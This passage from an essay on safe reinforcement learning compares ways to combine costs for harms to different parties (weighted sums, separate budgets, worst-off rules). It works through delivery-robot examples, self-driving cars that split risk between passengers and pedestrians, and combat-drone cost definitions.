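| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

If PPO averaged 125 unsafe steps per run in some environment, a violation of 0.593 would mean about 84 unsafe steps and a violation of 0.026 about 28. The scores are good evidence of how well each algorithm stays under a limit. The Lagrangian methods came close to meeting the limit but lost most of the reward, while CPO kept most of the reward but far exceeded the limit. This result contradicted the earlier paper on CPO, which Achiam also co-wrote.

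The violation formula ignores the first 25 unsafe steps, so a robot with 25 of them scores the same as a robot with none. PPO-Lagrangian's violation of 0.026 therefore doesn't mean that it did 2.6% as much harm as PPO. Over all of training, it had about a quarter as many unsafe steps. The scores also don't show what the robots hit. In the Button task, a cost of 25 could come entirely from wrong buttons or entirely from gremlins. The software already records each kind separately, so researchers could publish the breakdown with little extra work.

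A low cost can also mean that the robot hardly did anything. On the six environments with a four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian had a violation of only 0.021, but its return was 0.0.

### What Safety-Gymnasium kept

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the benchmark on newer simulation software. It added, among other things, two more robots, tasks for several agents, speed limits, and camera-based tasks on a construction site with exhaust fans and fuel drums. It kept the hazards, vases, pillars and gremlins, including the vase at level 1 that adds nothing to the cost, and used a threshold of 25 for every algorithm tested.

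The mathematical definition allows any number of costs, each with its own threshold, but in practice a user gets only one. The sample code in Safety-Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* receives a single cost along with the reward at each step and adds up the costs over the run.

Combining costs is sometimes harmless. In one of the new tasks, a robot hand has to keep three joints of its forefinger within set angles, and the cost is 1 if any of them is outside its range. All three joints belong to the same machine, so the same owner pays for the repair whichever one breaks. Combining costs becomes a problem when the losses fall on different parties. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully included constraints based on the needs of people who work with machines.

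In their results, robots again stay safe by doing very little. In the harder Goal task with the four-legged robot, all eight algorithms that took costs into account finished under the limit, and seven of them had a cost of zero. None of the eight earned even 1% of the reward that PPO earned without constraints.

A single cost is still standard. The benchmark by Tomilin and colleagues uses one and keeps the limit of 25, and *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses one.

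Not everyone uses a threshold of 25. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) reports that researchers typically set a threshold for each task according to its difficulty. It also tested a uniform threshold of 20 on all its Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Returns in Push and Button fell to near zero for every method, so the scores no longer showed which method was better. Keeping the scores informative is a good reason to relax a benchmark's threshold, but a task's difficulty doesn't make more harm acceptable.

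### Twenty falls or ten contacts

Suppose the delivery robot can spend a month on either of two routes. On Route A, which has broken paving, it would fall 20 times, touch no one and earn a reward of 80. On Route B, which is smooth but crowded, it would fall 5 times, knock into 10 people and earn a reward of 100. The threshold is 25 a month.

If each event has a cost of 1, route A has a total cost of 20 and route B has a total cost of 15. Route B has a lower cost and a higher reward, so the robot chooses it, and anyone who saw only the totals would think it was safer.

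Now let one contact count as much as $w$ falls, so that route B costs $5 + 10w$.

| Weight of a contact | Cost of route B | The robot's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | Below 20 | B, which has the lower cost |
| 1.5 to 2 | 20 to 25 | B, for its higher reward |
| Above 2 | Above 25 | A, because B breaks the limit |

For weights between 1.5 and 2, the robot takes a route that is usually less safe than A, and never safer, by its own cost function. A separate limit of one contact a month doesn't require anyone to choose $w$, and it rules out route B, which has ten contacts.

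All this assumes that the robot keeps to one route. In a constrained Markov decision process it can also divide its deliveries between the two, and then no finite weight rules out route B completely. If it sends a share $q$ of its deliveries along B, the constraint is

$$20(1-q) + (5 + 10w)\,q \le 25$$

For $w$ above 2, the largest share this allows is $q = 1/(2w-3)$. With a weight of 3, the robot sends a third of its deliveries along B and knocks into 3.3 people a month on average. With a weight of 6.5, it sends 10% of them along B and knocks into one person a month on average. The separate limit of one contact allows the same 10% share.

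A weight of 6.5 and a limit of one contact therefore look interchangeable, but they give different results when conditions change. Suppose the council repairs the paving on route A, and the robot's falls there drop from 20 to 10. Under the separate limit, the robot still knocks into one person a month. Under the weighted sum, fewer falls leave room for more contacts, so the robot moves a quarter of its deliveries to route B and knocks into 2.5 people a month, which makes the streets more dangerous for everyone else.

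### The case for and against weights

For any number of parties, let $J_i(\pi)$ be the expected harm or damage to party $i$ under policy $\pi$. A weighted sum limits the total:

$$w_1 J_1(\pi) + w_2 J_2(\pi) + \cdots + w_n J_n(\pi) \le d$$

The moral case for weights is that a rule that refuses all trade-offs will sometimes accept enormous harm for a tiny benefit. If the only way to avoid brushing against one person's sleeve were to wreck 200 robots, most people would accept the brush. Weights also make the trade-off explicit, so others can object to it. In practice, an engineer has to tune only one threshold and one multiplier, and is less likely to set limits that contradict each other.

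The problem with totals is that they treat harm to different parties as interchangeable, so each reduction in harm to one party allows more harm to another. Repairing the paving allowed extra contacts on route B, and the people there got nothing in return.

An agent may do very badly on one objective even when the weights seem right, as *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) points out. Whether this happens depends on which combinations of outcomes are achievable, and designers don't know that in advance. *FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) adds that a weighted sum cannot capture some ideas of fairness, such as making the worst-off party as well off as possible.

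The weights themselves are also hard to choose, since "one contact" could be a bump or a broken hip.

### A separate budget for each party

The alternative is to use the several limits that the standard model allows, and give every party its own:

$$J_i(\pi) \le d_i \quad \text{for every party } i$$

*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) applies the same idea to individual actions. Its agent can have one budget for collisions and another for battery use, and an action counts as safe only if it is safe under both.

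Separate budgets prevent the robot from offsetting extra contacts with fewer falls. They also let designers base each limit on suitable evidence, such as pain studies for people and repair bills for the machine. Ray and colleagues give another reason, though they don't use it to argue for separate budgets. They say a cost for "do not physically strike a human" stays relevant whatever the agent is building, so it should carry over between tasks. A combined cost that also includes pressing wrong buttons would be much harder to reuse.

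A budget still implies an exchange rate. If the limit on contacts rises from one a month to two, the robot can move another tenth of its deliveries to route B and earn 2 more units of reward. The Lagrange multiplier on contacts is therefore 2, so the designer gives up 2 units of reward for each contact prevented. The designer did not choose this figure, and it would be higher if route B earned more reward.

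A budget also gives an agent no reason to reduce harm that is already below the limit. Ray and colleagues defend this by arguing that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which a lower cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. That is probably true of the torque in a robot's joint, but it is not true of knocking people over, because knocking over nobody is better than knocking over one person. A robot with a budget of one contact a month has no reason to avoid that contact if the detour would reduce its reward.

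Training gets harder with several cost limits. In *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) took single-cost tasks from Safety-Gymnasium and another benchmark and gave each task three costs: one for collisions or crossing a boundary, one for going too fast and one for going too slowly. They describe three existing ways for an algorithm to handle several costs during training. It can respond to all of them equally, pick one at random for each update, or concentrate on the one that exceeds its limit by the most.

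That last method again compares harm to one party with harm to another. If the robot is 10 falls over one limit and 3 contacts over another, the algorithm works on reducing falls, because 10 is more than 3. It therefore treats a fall and a contact as equals, which the designer may have chosen separate budgets to avoid. Dividing each excess by its own limit would change the comparison, but the limits would then act as the weights.

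Yao and colleagues instead look at the direction in which each cost pushes the policy. Counting two costs that push in nearly the same direction is redundant and makes the agent too cautious, while two that push in opposite directions can leave training stuck. Their method goes through the costs in random order and drops any that is redundant or in conflict with one it has already kept. It then picks one of the remaining costs at random for the update. An update may therefore account for the robot's falls and ignore its contacts with people, but because the order is random, the harm ignored isn't always the same party's.

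### Limits that no policy can meet

The owner might want at most 10 falls a month, while the council allows at most one contact. The robot has to send at least two-thirds of its deliveries along route B to meet the owner's limit, but at most a tenth to meet the council's, so no division of the deliveries satisfies both.

A Lagrangian method keeps training without reporting that the two limits contradict each other. Its multipliers for falls and contacts both keep rising, because the policy never satisfies both limits. The division of deliveries between routes then depends on how fast each multiplier rises. If both have the same learning rate and the robot finds its best route after each adjustment of the multipliers, it sends about 49% of its deliveries along route B over many rounds of training, with 4.9 contacts and 12.6 falls a month. If the contact multiplier has a learning rate ten times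 higher, the share drops to 20%, with 2 contacts and 17 falls. Someone who changes a learning rate to make training run more smoothly could therefore more than double the number of people the robot hits.

Mathematical guarantees often exclude this case. The convergence proof by Yao and colleagues, for example, assumes that some policy meets every limit.

Two costs can conflict during training even when their limits are compatible. In an example from the same paper, a car must stay in its lane and, to avoid causing congestion, keep above a minimum speed. For an unskilled driver, reducing one cost may increase the other, but a better driver can satisfy both limits.

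Limits can also become impossible to meet partway through a run, such as when a car is too close to a cliff to stop in time. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls such states infeasible.

Conflicts like these are an argument for weights, because a weighted total always lets the robot rank two bad options. Designers who prefer separate budgets can instead decide in advance which limit takes priority, so that the outcome is at least deliberate. If the limit on contacts takes priority, the robot makes a tenth of its deliveries by route B and has one contact and 18.5 falls a month, which leaves the owner unhappy.

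### Protecting whoever is worst off

A third method looks only at the party with the highest risk and tries to make that risk as low as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_i\; w_i J_i(\pi)$$

Park and colleagues developed an algorithm for the mirror image of this problem, in which the agent maximises its smallest return. They illustrate the problem with a choice between three actions. The first gives 3 points to one objective and nothing to the other, the second does the reverse, and the third gives 1 point to each. An agent that maximises the sum never picks the third action, and it may pick the first every time, which leaves the second objective with nothing. The fairest policy picks each of the first two actions half the time, so each objective gets 1.5 points on average.

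If the objectives stand for two people, the coin is fair over a long series of choices, but in any single choice one person gets 3 points and the other gets nothing. In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) show that randomised policies and policies that change over time can improve fairness. One of their methods tracks what each objective has received so far, which allows a policy to favour each objective in turn.

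The moral case for this rule is that the person who bears the greatest risk has the strongest complaint. Someone the robot keeps knocking over can still object, even if the total harm across the city is low.

To apply the rule to the delivery robot, designers also need a minimum reward and a common scale for harm. Without a minimum reward, say 80, the robot would stay at home, where nobody is at risk. If one contact counts the same as one fall, the rule sends 80% of deliveries along route B, which gives 8 falls and 8 contacts a month. The rule then treats the owner of a robot that falls 8 times as being just as badly off as the people it hits. If a contact counts as 10 falls, the share drops to 17%, with 1.7 contacts a month. Designers can't avoid choosing $w$ by protecting the worst-off party, because they need $w$ to work out who that is.

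Park and colleagues also prove that finding the best worst case is equivalent to finding the right weights for an ordinary weighted sum. On the scale where a contact equals a fall, those weights are 0.4 for falls and 0.6 for contacts, so one contact counts as much as 1.5 falls. This rate depends on the routes available, not on any judgement about how bad it is to be hit. It is the rate at which the two routes have the same cost, so the weights alone don't determine how the robot should divide its deliveries between them. The algorithm handles such ties by adding a small bonus for randomness.

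The worst-off rule does have one clear advantage, which appears when the council repairs the paving:

| Rule | Contacts a month, broken paving | Contacts a month, repaired paving |
|---|---|---|
| One total, contact counts as 1 fall | 10 | 10 |
| One total, contact counts as 6.5 falls | 1 | 2.5 |
| Separate limit of one contact | 1 | 1 |
| Worst-off rule, contact counts as 10 falls | 1.7 | 1.0 |

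This is the only rule here under which the repair also helps the people on route B. When the robot falls less often on route A, the rule moves deliveries to that route until the owner and the passers-by are equally badly off again.

The main objection is that the rule counts only the worst-off party's risk. Suppose a shopkeeper whose window is beside the robot's charging station faces a high risk whatever the robot does. The rule then ranks hitting no pedestrians and hitting several as equal, as long as the pedestrians' risk stays below the shopkeeper's. Designers can fix this by minimising the second-highest risk next, then the third, and so on. A harder problem is that, to reduce the highest risk even slightly, the rule would impose any amount of extra risk on the better-off parties, up to the level of the worst-off.

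For the delivery robot, combining the methods seems best. Falls and late parcels are losses to the owner, who can reasonably trade one against the other, so they can share a weighted budget. Contacts with people should have their own limit, with more serious injuries counting for more, and that limit should take priority over the owner's budget if the two conflict. Even then, the robot could use up its whole allowance on one woman who lives on route B and walks slowly. A separate limit for each person would protect her, but the robot would have to recognise her and keep a record of its contacts with her.

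## Dividing road risk between passengers and others

Unlike a delivery robot, which carries only parcels, a self-driving car carries people, and it can sometimes make them safer by putting someone outside in more danger. Researchers on self-driving cars have therefore built several versions of the same car, each protecting a different party, and compared the results, which is unusual in this field.

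### One collision, two injuries

A plain collision cost does not depend on who is involved. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train a car to swerve around sudden obstacles on slippery roads. They measure how close the car is to overlapping an obstacle and how close it is to skidding out of control, and the worse of these two margins largely determines the cost. Their formula represents the obstacle as a rectangle with a size, position and angle. As with the drone in the forest, a fallen crate and a cyclist who fill the same rectangle therefore have the same cost.

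The same crash can also injure the people in it very differently. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, estimate the harm to each party separately, using a model fitted to US crash records. For a collision between A and B, they first work out how abruptly A's speed changes:

$$\Delta v_A = u \cdot \frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B}$$

Here $m$ is mass and $u$ is the speed of one party relative to the other, which depends on how fast each is moving and the angle at which they collide. They then turn this into a harm between 0 and 1, based on the probability of at least a serious injury:

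$$H_A = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,c_0 - c_1 \Delta v_A - c_{\text{area}}}}$$

The constants come from the crash data, and $c_{\text{area}}$ depends on where the impact is. Geisslinger and colleagues fit one curve for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists. They leave out property damage. They also leave out age and gender, so that the car cannot favour one kind of person over another.

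Suppose a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian who is standing still. The pedestrian's speed changes by 9.5 metres per second and the car's by 0.5. A cost function that assigns 1 to each collision would count this as one event and would not record the difference between the two changes in speed.

*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) brought this harm model into safe reinforcement learning. It lists only one set of constants, $c_0 = 4.457$ and $c_1 = 0.177$. If these apply to everyone, and speeds are in metres per second, the harm in this example is about 0.059 for the pedestrian and 0.012 for the passenger. The passenger's figure is mostly an artefact, because the curve gives a harm of 0.011 even at zero speed. At 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), the pedestrian's harm is only 0.25, which looks much too low. The model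 ranks the two parties correctly but probably understates the gap between them.

### A selfish car and an ethical one

Li and Okhrin's agent chooses the car's speed and its position across the lane, and ordinary controllers do the steering and braking. The agent earns reward for making progress, and a Lagrangian method pushes its cost towards a limit. The cost comes from the following steps:

1. The software predicts where everyone nearby will go. For vehicles it uses a neural network. For pedestrians and cyclists it uses the path they really took in the recorded data, with random noise added.
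2. It checks whether the car's outline will overlap anyone's predicted outline. If not, the probability of a collision with that person is 0.
3. If the outlines do overlap, the probability is $e^{-D^2/2}$, where $D$ is the distance between the car and the other party's predicted position, measured in standard deviations of the prediction. At one standard deviation this gives 61%, and at two it gives 14%.
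4. It multiplies the probability by the harm to each party, and keeps the highest value along the planned path as that party's risk.

Oddly, the second step assigns a risk of exactly 0 to a car whose planned path passes ten centimetres from a cyclist, provided the predicted outlines don't touch.

The "selfish" cost is ten times the average risk that other road users pose to the car. The "ethical" cost covers everyone and uses three terms that Li and Okhrin took from Geisslinger and colleagues:

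$$J_{\text{ethical}} = 3.33\,(J_B + J_E + J_M)$$

- $J_B$ is the average risk across all road users, including the car.
- $J_E$ is the equality term, the average difference in risk between two road users.
- $J_M$ is the maximin term, the greatest harm that any road user could suffer, however unlikely it is, raised to a power of at least 1.

Li and Okhrin give equal weight to all road users in their experiments, but point out that a designer could give more weight to pedestrians and cyclists.

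With these weights, the equality term can reward the car for raising one person's risk without lowering anyone else's. Suppose a passenger has a risk of 0.01 and a cyclist has a risk of 0.05. The average is 0.03 and the difference is 0.04, so the total is 0.07. If the car raises the passenger's risk to 0.03 and leaves the cyclist's unchanged, the average rises to 0.04 but the difference falls to 0.02, so the total drops to 0.06 although nobody is safer. The same happens with any number of road users, since raising the risk of whoever is safest reduces the equality term by twice as much as it increases the average. The maximin term doesn't prevent this unless the passenger is also the person who could suffer the greatest harm. A car will rarely have a way to endanger only its own passenger, and the reward for making progress gives it other goals, but a smaller weight on equality would remove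 the incentive.

Li and Okhrin trained their agents in a simulator on 1,300 traffic scenes that Waymo, a self-driving car company, had recorded in six US cities. They then tested the agents on 75 new scenes. The first row of the table is for an agent with no risk cost.

| Cost | Limit | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Selfish | 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.119 |
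| Ethical | 1.0 | 0.031 | 0.099 |
| Selfish | 0.75 | 0.044 | 0.157 |
| Ethical | 0.75 | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| Selfish | 0.6 | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Ethical | 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.071 |

Either cost makes everyone much safer than no cost, partly because a car that avoids crashes for its own sake also spares others. The selfish car is also less selfish than its name suggests. Its reward, like that of every agent in the study, includes a penalty of 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist and 10 for hitting a vehicle. (Leaving the road also costs 15.)

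Surprisingly, the ethical car was safer for its own passengers than the selfish car at the two stricter limits. Li and Okhrin conclude that considerate driving benefits the car too. That may be right, but the two costs are on different scales, so the same limit is not equally strict for both. With one other road user and the risks in the first row, the selfish cost would be at most 0.82, while the ethical cost would be at least 1.85. The ethical car therefore has to change its driving much more to meet a limit of 0.6, and the extra caution could account for its lower risk. The differences are also small compared with the variation between scenes. At the strictest limit, the risk to others was 0.071 ± 0.074 for the ethical car and 0.099 ± 0.070 for the selfish one.

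Changing the cost function wasn't enough to change who was protected. When Li and Okhrin trained a simpler agent without memory of past observations, the risk to others was higher with the ethical cost than with the selfish one at all three limits (0.213 compared with 0.158 at the strictest). High-risk moments are rare in ordinary traffic, and an agent that doesn't learn enough from them won't protect pedestrians, even if its cost function includes the risk to pedestrians.

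The planner by Geisslinger and colleagues, the source of these terms, doesn't learn to drive. At each step it generates many possible paths, sets aside any that exceed a maximum acceptable risk unless there is no alternative, and picks the one with the lowest cost. Geisslinger and colleagues compared it with a selfish version in 2,000 simulated scenarios, looking at the 100 highest risks for each group. The risk to the car was similar under both versions, but the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, was much lower under the ethical one. However, the total harm to people outside the car from crashes in the simulations was about the same under both. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes. Both explanations are plausible, but lower predicted risk is weaker evidence than fewer injuries would have been.

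### The danger as others see it

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, criticize these planners for estimating everyone's risk from what the car knows. If a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in front, its sensors may show that the gap is big enough, but the other driver could not have seen it coming.

Their study is about planning, not reinforcement learning. The car solves an optimisation problem at every time step to find its next movements, and the only trained part is the module that predicts how others will move. The comparison is still useful here, because they changed only whose risk the car minimises:

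- The egoistic cost adds up the risk of collision as the car sees it.
- The altruistic cost adds up the risk as each of the other road users would see it, given what they can predict about the car.
- The collective cost is the average of these two.

The newer comparison covered 683 scenarios, most at T-junctions and the rest at merging points and on a US highway. Compared with the egoistic car, the collective car accepted 7.5% to 8.7% more risk and reduced the risk to each of the others by 8.4% to 22.3%. These percentages have different baselines, so they don't show how many injuries one side would take on to spare the other. But they suggest that protecting others increases the risk to passengers, which Li and Okhrin's work does not suggest. The newer comparison is probably the better guide on this point because its three cost functions share the same planner and weighting.

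The altruistic car did worst overall. It put itself at much greater risk without consistently making others much safer than the collective car did. At the T-junctions, it also covered less ground than the egoistic car and, on average, came closer to the nearest vehicle, so a car that ignores its own safety can obstruct other vehicles.

The collective car's behavior depended heavily on how well others could predict it. In one merging scenario, it sped up and took a narrow gap when the other drivers were fairly sure what it would do, but slowed down and merged behind them when they were less sure. A considerate driver would do the same. However, Tolksdorf and colleagues set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, as low, moderate or high, while a real car would have to estimate it. The other vehicles in the junction simulations also never reacted to the car, so none could brake to let it in.

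The researchers calculated crash severity from the vehicles' speeds and which parts collided, but they simplified how speed entered the calculation for the other vehicle. As a result, the egoistic and altruistic costs differ mainly in who can predict whom, and much less in who would be hurt more. They expect a better severity model to widen the difference between the two costs.

### Who is hurt and who is to blame

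Another approach asks whether the car would be at fault. In 2017, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the company Mobileye proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that turns ideas such as "keep a safe distance" into formulas. A car following another must leave a gap of at least

$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right\}$$

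where $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The formula assumes the worst. The front car brakes as hard as it can, at $b_{\max}$, while the rear car accelerates at $a$ during its response time $\rho$ and only then brakes, at $b_{\min}$ or harder. If both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with a response time of half a second, an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and braking of 4 for the rear car and 8 for the front one, the gap has to be about 40 metres.

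Similar rules cover cutting in, giving way and driving where the view is blocked. If every road user follows them, and the assumptions about braking and response times hold, there are no collisions. If only the self-driving car follows them, it may still be in a collision but will not have caused it. An engineer can check this without estimating anyone's injuries or predicting exactly what others will do, which is an advantage over the risk-based costs.

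The RSS formula has no term for injury, so a lorry must leave the same gap behind a motorcycle as behind another lorry that brakes equally hard, although the motorcyclist is far more likely to die in a collision. RSS also needs assumptions about how others will reasonably behave, so a car can follow the rules and still hit a child who runs out from behind a parked van faster than assumed.

One of Li and Okhrin's test scenes shows how penalizing blame can differ from penalizing harm. The car is on a main road, and another vehicle turns into its path when it should have given way. The agent with no risk cost kept its speed and crashed. The ethical agent had priority but slowed down and let the other vehicle in. Under RSS, the first agent would still have been partly at fault, because a driver with right of way must avoid a collision if possible. But a cost that counted only collisions for which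 the car was legally to blame might not have penalized the crash.

Geisslinger and colleagues combine the two ideas. Their planner reduces the weight of a person's risk in the average by a fraction $r$, which rises with that person's responsibility for the danger. The planner can treat someone as responsible if a collision would happen only where they could not legally be, for example because they ran a red light. Drivers of heavier vehicles also have a small $r$ whatever they do, since they bring more danger to the road. The fraction is always below 1, so everyone's risk keeps some weight.

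Geisslinger and colleagues defend this rule as fair and as a way to discourage people from stepping in front of cars they know will stop. A child who runs into the road would lose some protection under the same rule. They acknowledge that a careless pedestrian differs from one who is running for his life, and that the software may not be able to tell them apart. They haven't yet tested this part of the planner, because the road users in their simulations don't react to the car.

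### Whose risk should count for more

Suppose a car with one passenger can't stop before it reaches a pedestrian on a crossing. It has three options, and the risks are each person's chance of serious injury:

| Action | Passenger's risk | Pedestrian's risk | Chance of any collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 1% | 20% | 40% |
| Brake and swerve | 6% | 8% | 70% |
| Steer into a wall | 15% | 0% | 100% |

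Braking in lane is the least likely option to end in a collision, so it minimizes a plain collision cost. It also minimizes a selfish cost. If harm to both people counts equally, swerving is best, with a total risk of 14%, compared with 15% for the wall and 21% for braking.

More generally, let the pedestrian's risk count $k$ times as much as the passenger's. A $k$ below 1 favours passengers, a $k$ of 1 treats everyone equally, and a $k$ above 1 favours people who didn't choose the risk. The car should brake in lane if $k$ is below 0.42, swerve if it is between 0.42 and 1.125, and hit the wall if it is above 1.125.

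The practical case for favouring passengers is that it may sell more self-driving cars. Berkey (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, cites a US survey in which most people would rather buy a car that puts its occupants first. If self-driving cars are much safer than human drivers, a passenger-first car that sells well could be better for pedestrians than an impartial one that doesn't. Suppose the passenger-first car halves the danger to pedestrians and replaces 40% of human drivers, while the impartial car cuts the danger by 60% but replaces only 20%. Pedestrian injuries would fall by 20% with the passenger-first car and by 12% with the impartial one.

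Berkey objects that the gains and losses would fall on different people. Self-driving cars will probably be expensive at first, so a car that favours its occupants would shift risk from richer people to poorer ones. The argument from sales also justifies only as much favouritism as buyers insist on, and nobody knows how much that is. Berkey concludes that it would be wrong for any company to be the first to sell cars that systematically favour their occupants, but that once one company does, it is probably permissible for others to follow. If that is right, a single unscrupulous company could change what is morally permissible for the whole industry, which is a good reason for governments to settle the matter.

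Equal treatment is the simplest approach to defend, because an injury is just as bad for the person who suffers it inside the car or outside. It also suits people who are passengers on some days and pedestrians on others, since they gain from the lowest total risk. It appeals less to pedestrians who never ride in these cars. Equal weights don't produce equal risks. In the simulations by Geisslinger and colleagues, pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than car occupants under the ethical planner, because they are hurt more when they are hit. Geisslinger and colleagues note that the European Commission's *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) asks for them to have a similar level of protection.

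The formulas in the three driving studies also treat road users equally, regardless of how many people are in each vehicle. In one of Berkey's cases, a bus with 31 people on board swerves into a self-driving car's lane on a cliff road. If the car stays in its lane, there is a 90% chance that the bus driver will lose control and everyone on board will die. If the car steers into the cliff wall, its only occupant has a 10% chance of dying. A planner that counts each vehicle once would correctly steer into the wall, because 90% is more than 10%. But if the danger to the bus were 5%, the same planner would stay in the lane to protect the car's occupant, even though this would mean 1.55 expected deaths on the bus rather than 0.1 in the car.

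*Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* (Kauppinen, 2020) argues for favouring people outside the car. It holds that people who voluntarily do something that foreseeably endangers others, when they have reasonable alternatives, should bear more of the risk if it goes wrong. This is a claim about fairness, so it applies even to drivers who aren't to blame. Someone who maintains a car well and drives it carefully has done nothing wrong, but he chose to put a heavy machine on the road and the pedestrian didn't. Kauppinen applies this reasoning to the users of self-driving cars and concludes that, other things being equal, the cars should shift risk from bystanders to users.

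Some passengers didn't choose the risk either, such as a child in the back seat or a disabled person with no other way to get to hospital. Kauppinen's condition about reasonable alternatives would excuse them, but a car can't easily check whether a passenger had any. He also thinks that a careful driver's liability is low, so an innocent pedestrian should still share some of the burden. That supports a $k$ somewhat above 1 rather than an absolute rule that passengers must take the risk.

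The same principle can count against pedestrians. Kauppinen describes three students who race into the road without looking, and argues that a truck driver should not swerve into a man on the footpath to save them. Most people would probably agree. But the driver in the story can see what is going on, and Kauppinen thinks people are better than software at making such judgements quickly. He counts this as a reason to restrict self-driving cars where they have to interact a lot with people. A less drastic solution would be to give everyone outside a vehicle the same extra weight and never reduce it for apparent rule-breaking. Apparent fault would be a terrible reason to hit a six-year-old, yet in the crossing example, a 60% discount for a pedestrian who seems to be at fault is enough to make the car brake in lane instead of swerving.

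The ninth of the twenty rules in *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), the German Ethics Commission's report for the transport ministry, states that people involved in creating the risks of mobility "must not sacrifice non-involved parties". It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

The rule clearly favours bystanders over passengers, but it doesn't set a value for $k$. It forbids sacrifice but leaves unclear whether exposing someone on a crossing to a 20% risk of serious injury counts as sacrifice. It also doesn't define who is non-involved. A pedestrian on the pavement presumably is and another driver presumably isn't, but a cyclist in traffic could be either. The Ethics Commission also refuses to require passengers to give up their lives for others. If a car could avoid a pedestrian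 only by driving off a cliff, its designer could therefore cite the Commission's report to justify protecting either the passenger or the pedestrian.

The report allows programming that minimises the number of victims if it reduces the risk to every road user "in equal measure", and compares this to vaccination, which is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who will suffer a side effect. Whether a car meets this condition depends on what it replaces. At the strictest limit, Li and Okhrin's ethical car reduced the risk to itself by 65% and the risk to others by 82% compared with the agent that had no risk cost, so both sides gained, though not equally. The collective car in the study by Tolksdorf and colleagues does not meet the condition if it replaces an egoistic car, because its passengers become less safe.

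## Adversaries, and harm that is the task

A self-driving car may endanger a pedestrian to protect its passenger, but no car in these studies earned reward for hitting anyone. A drone that fights other aircraft may earn reward for hitting them. Its designers still want it to be safe, but they usually mean that the drone itself should not crash.

### Three roles for an opponent

In the mathematics, an opponent can have any of three roles:

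- A source of danger matters only through what it does to the agent. A thunderstorm could take its place without changing the formulas.
- A target adds to the agent's reward when it suffers a loss.
- A protected person adds to a cost when the agent injures them, as a pedestrian would.

One person can move through all three within a minute. A fighter pilot who is attacking the agent is both a danger and a target. If he surrenders, or bails out of a burning aircraft, the law of war forbids anyone to attack him. Let $H_t$ be the harm that the agent does to him at step $t$, and let $z_t$ be 1 if he is protected and 0 if he is not. His part of the reward and cost would then be

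$$r_t = \alpha\,(1 - z_t)\,H_t, \qquad c_t = z_t\,H_t$$

where $\alpha$ is the reward for each unit of harm to a fighting opponent. The same injury counts as success at one step and as a violation at the next. The agent can learn the difference only if its observations reveal something about $z_t$. If the designer leaves $z_t$ out altogether, the agent earns $\alpha H_t$ in both cases, so it gets a reward for attacking a man who has given up.

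Many simulations of combat cannot represent this change because they are zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. In the terms of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, the agent has a caring coefficient of −1 for its opponent throughout. A pilot who surrenders instead of fighting to the death is much better off, and his opponent need not lose anything by it, but a zero-sum game has to score the pilot's gain as the opponent's loss.

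A simulation can also stop too early. If it ends when the opponent's aircraft breaks up, no state includes the pilot parachuting from it, so no cost function could penalize harm to him.

### Opponents to avoid and opponents to catch

*Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (Fu and Yang, 2026) trains a simulated reconnaissance drone to reach a target area without coming within range of the enemy's sensors. Only the enemy can shoot. The drone incurs a penalty whenever it is closer to a threat than a set "safety distance", and the penalty grows as it gets closer. This penalty and the route length go into one weighted sum, with no separate limit on either. The trained drone completed 88% of its missions, and the enemy detected it 0.24 times per run on average.

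Safety here means that the drone survives undetected, and the enemy counts only as a source of danger. The formulas don't include people on the ground, but this matters little here because an unarmed drone can directly hurt people only by falling on them.

The opponent has a different role in a simulated dogfight, where killing it is the task. Lu and Chen (2025), in *Empowering Aerial Maneuver Games Through Model-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use a constrained Markov decision process to train an agent for one-on-one fights at close range. They had found it hard to balance a reward for kills against a penalty for crashes, because small changes in their sizes produced an agent that flew recklessly or one that never engaged. They therefore removed crashes from the reward and limited them separately with what they call a crash-rate budget.

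The cost is 1 if the agent loses its own aircraft by accident, either by crashing or by overloading the airframe, and 0 otherwise. This is a narrow definition even of the agent's own safety, since an agent shot down in every fight would have a cost of zero. According to one passage of the paper, the budget limits the likelihood of being shot down, but this contradicts the definition of the cost.

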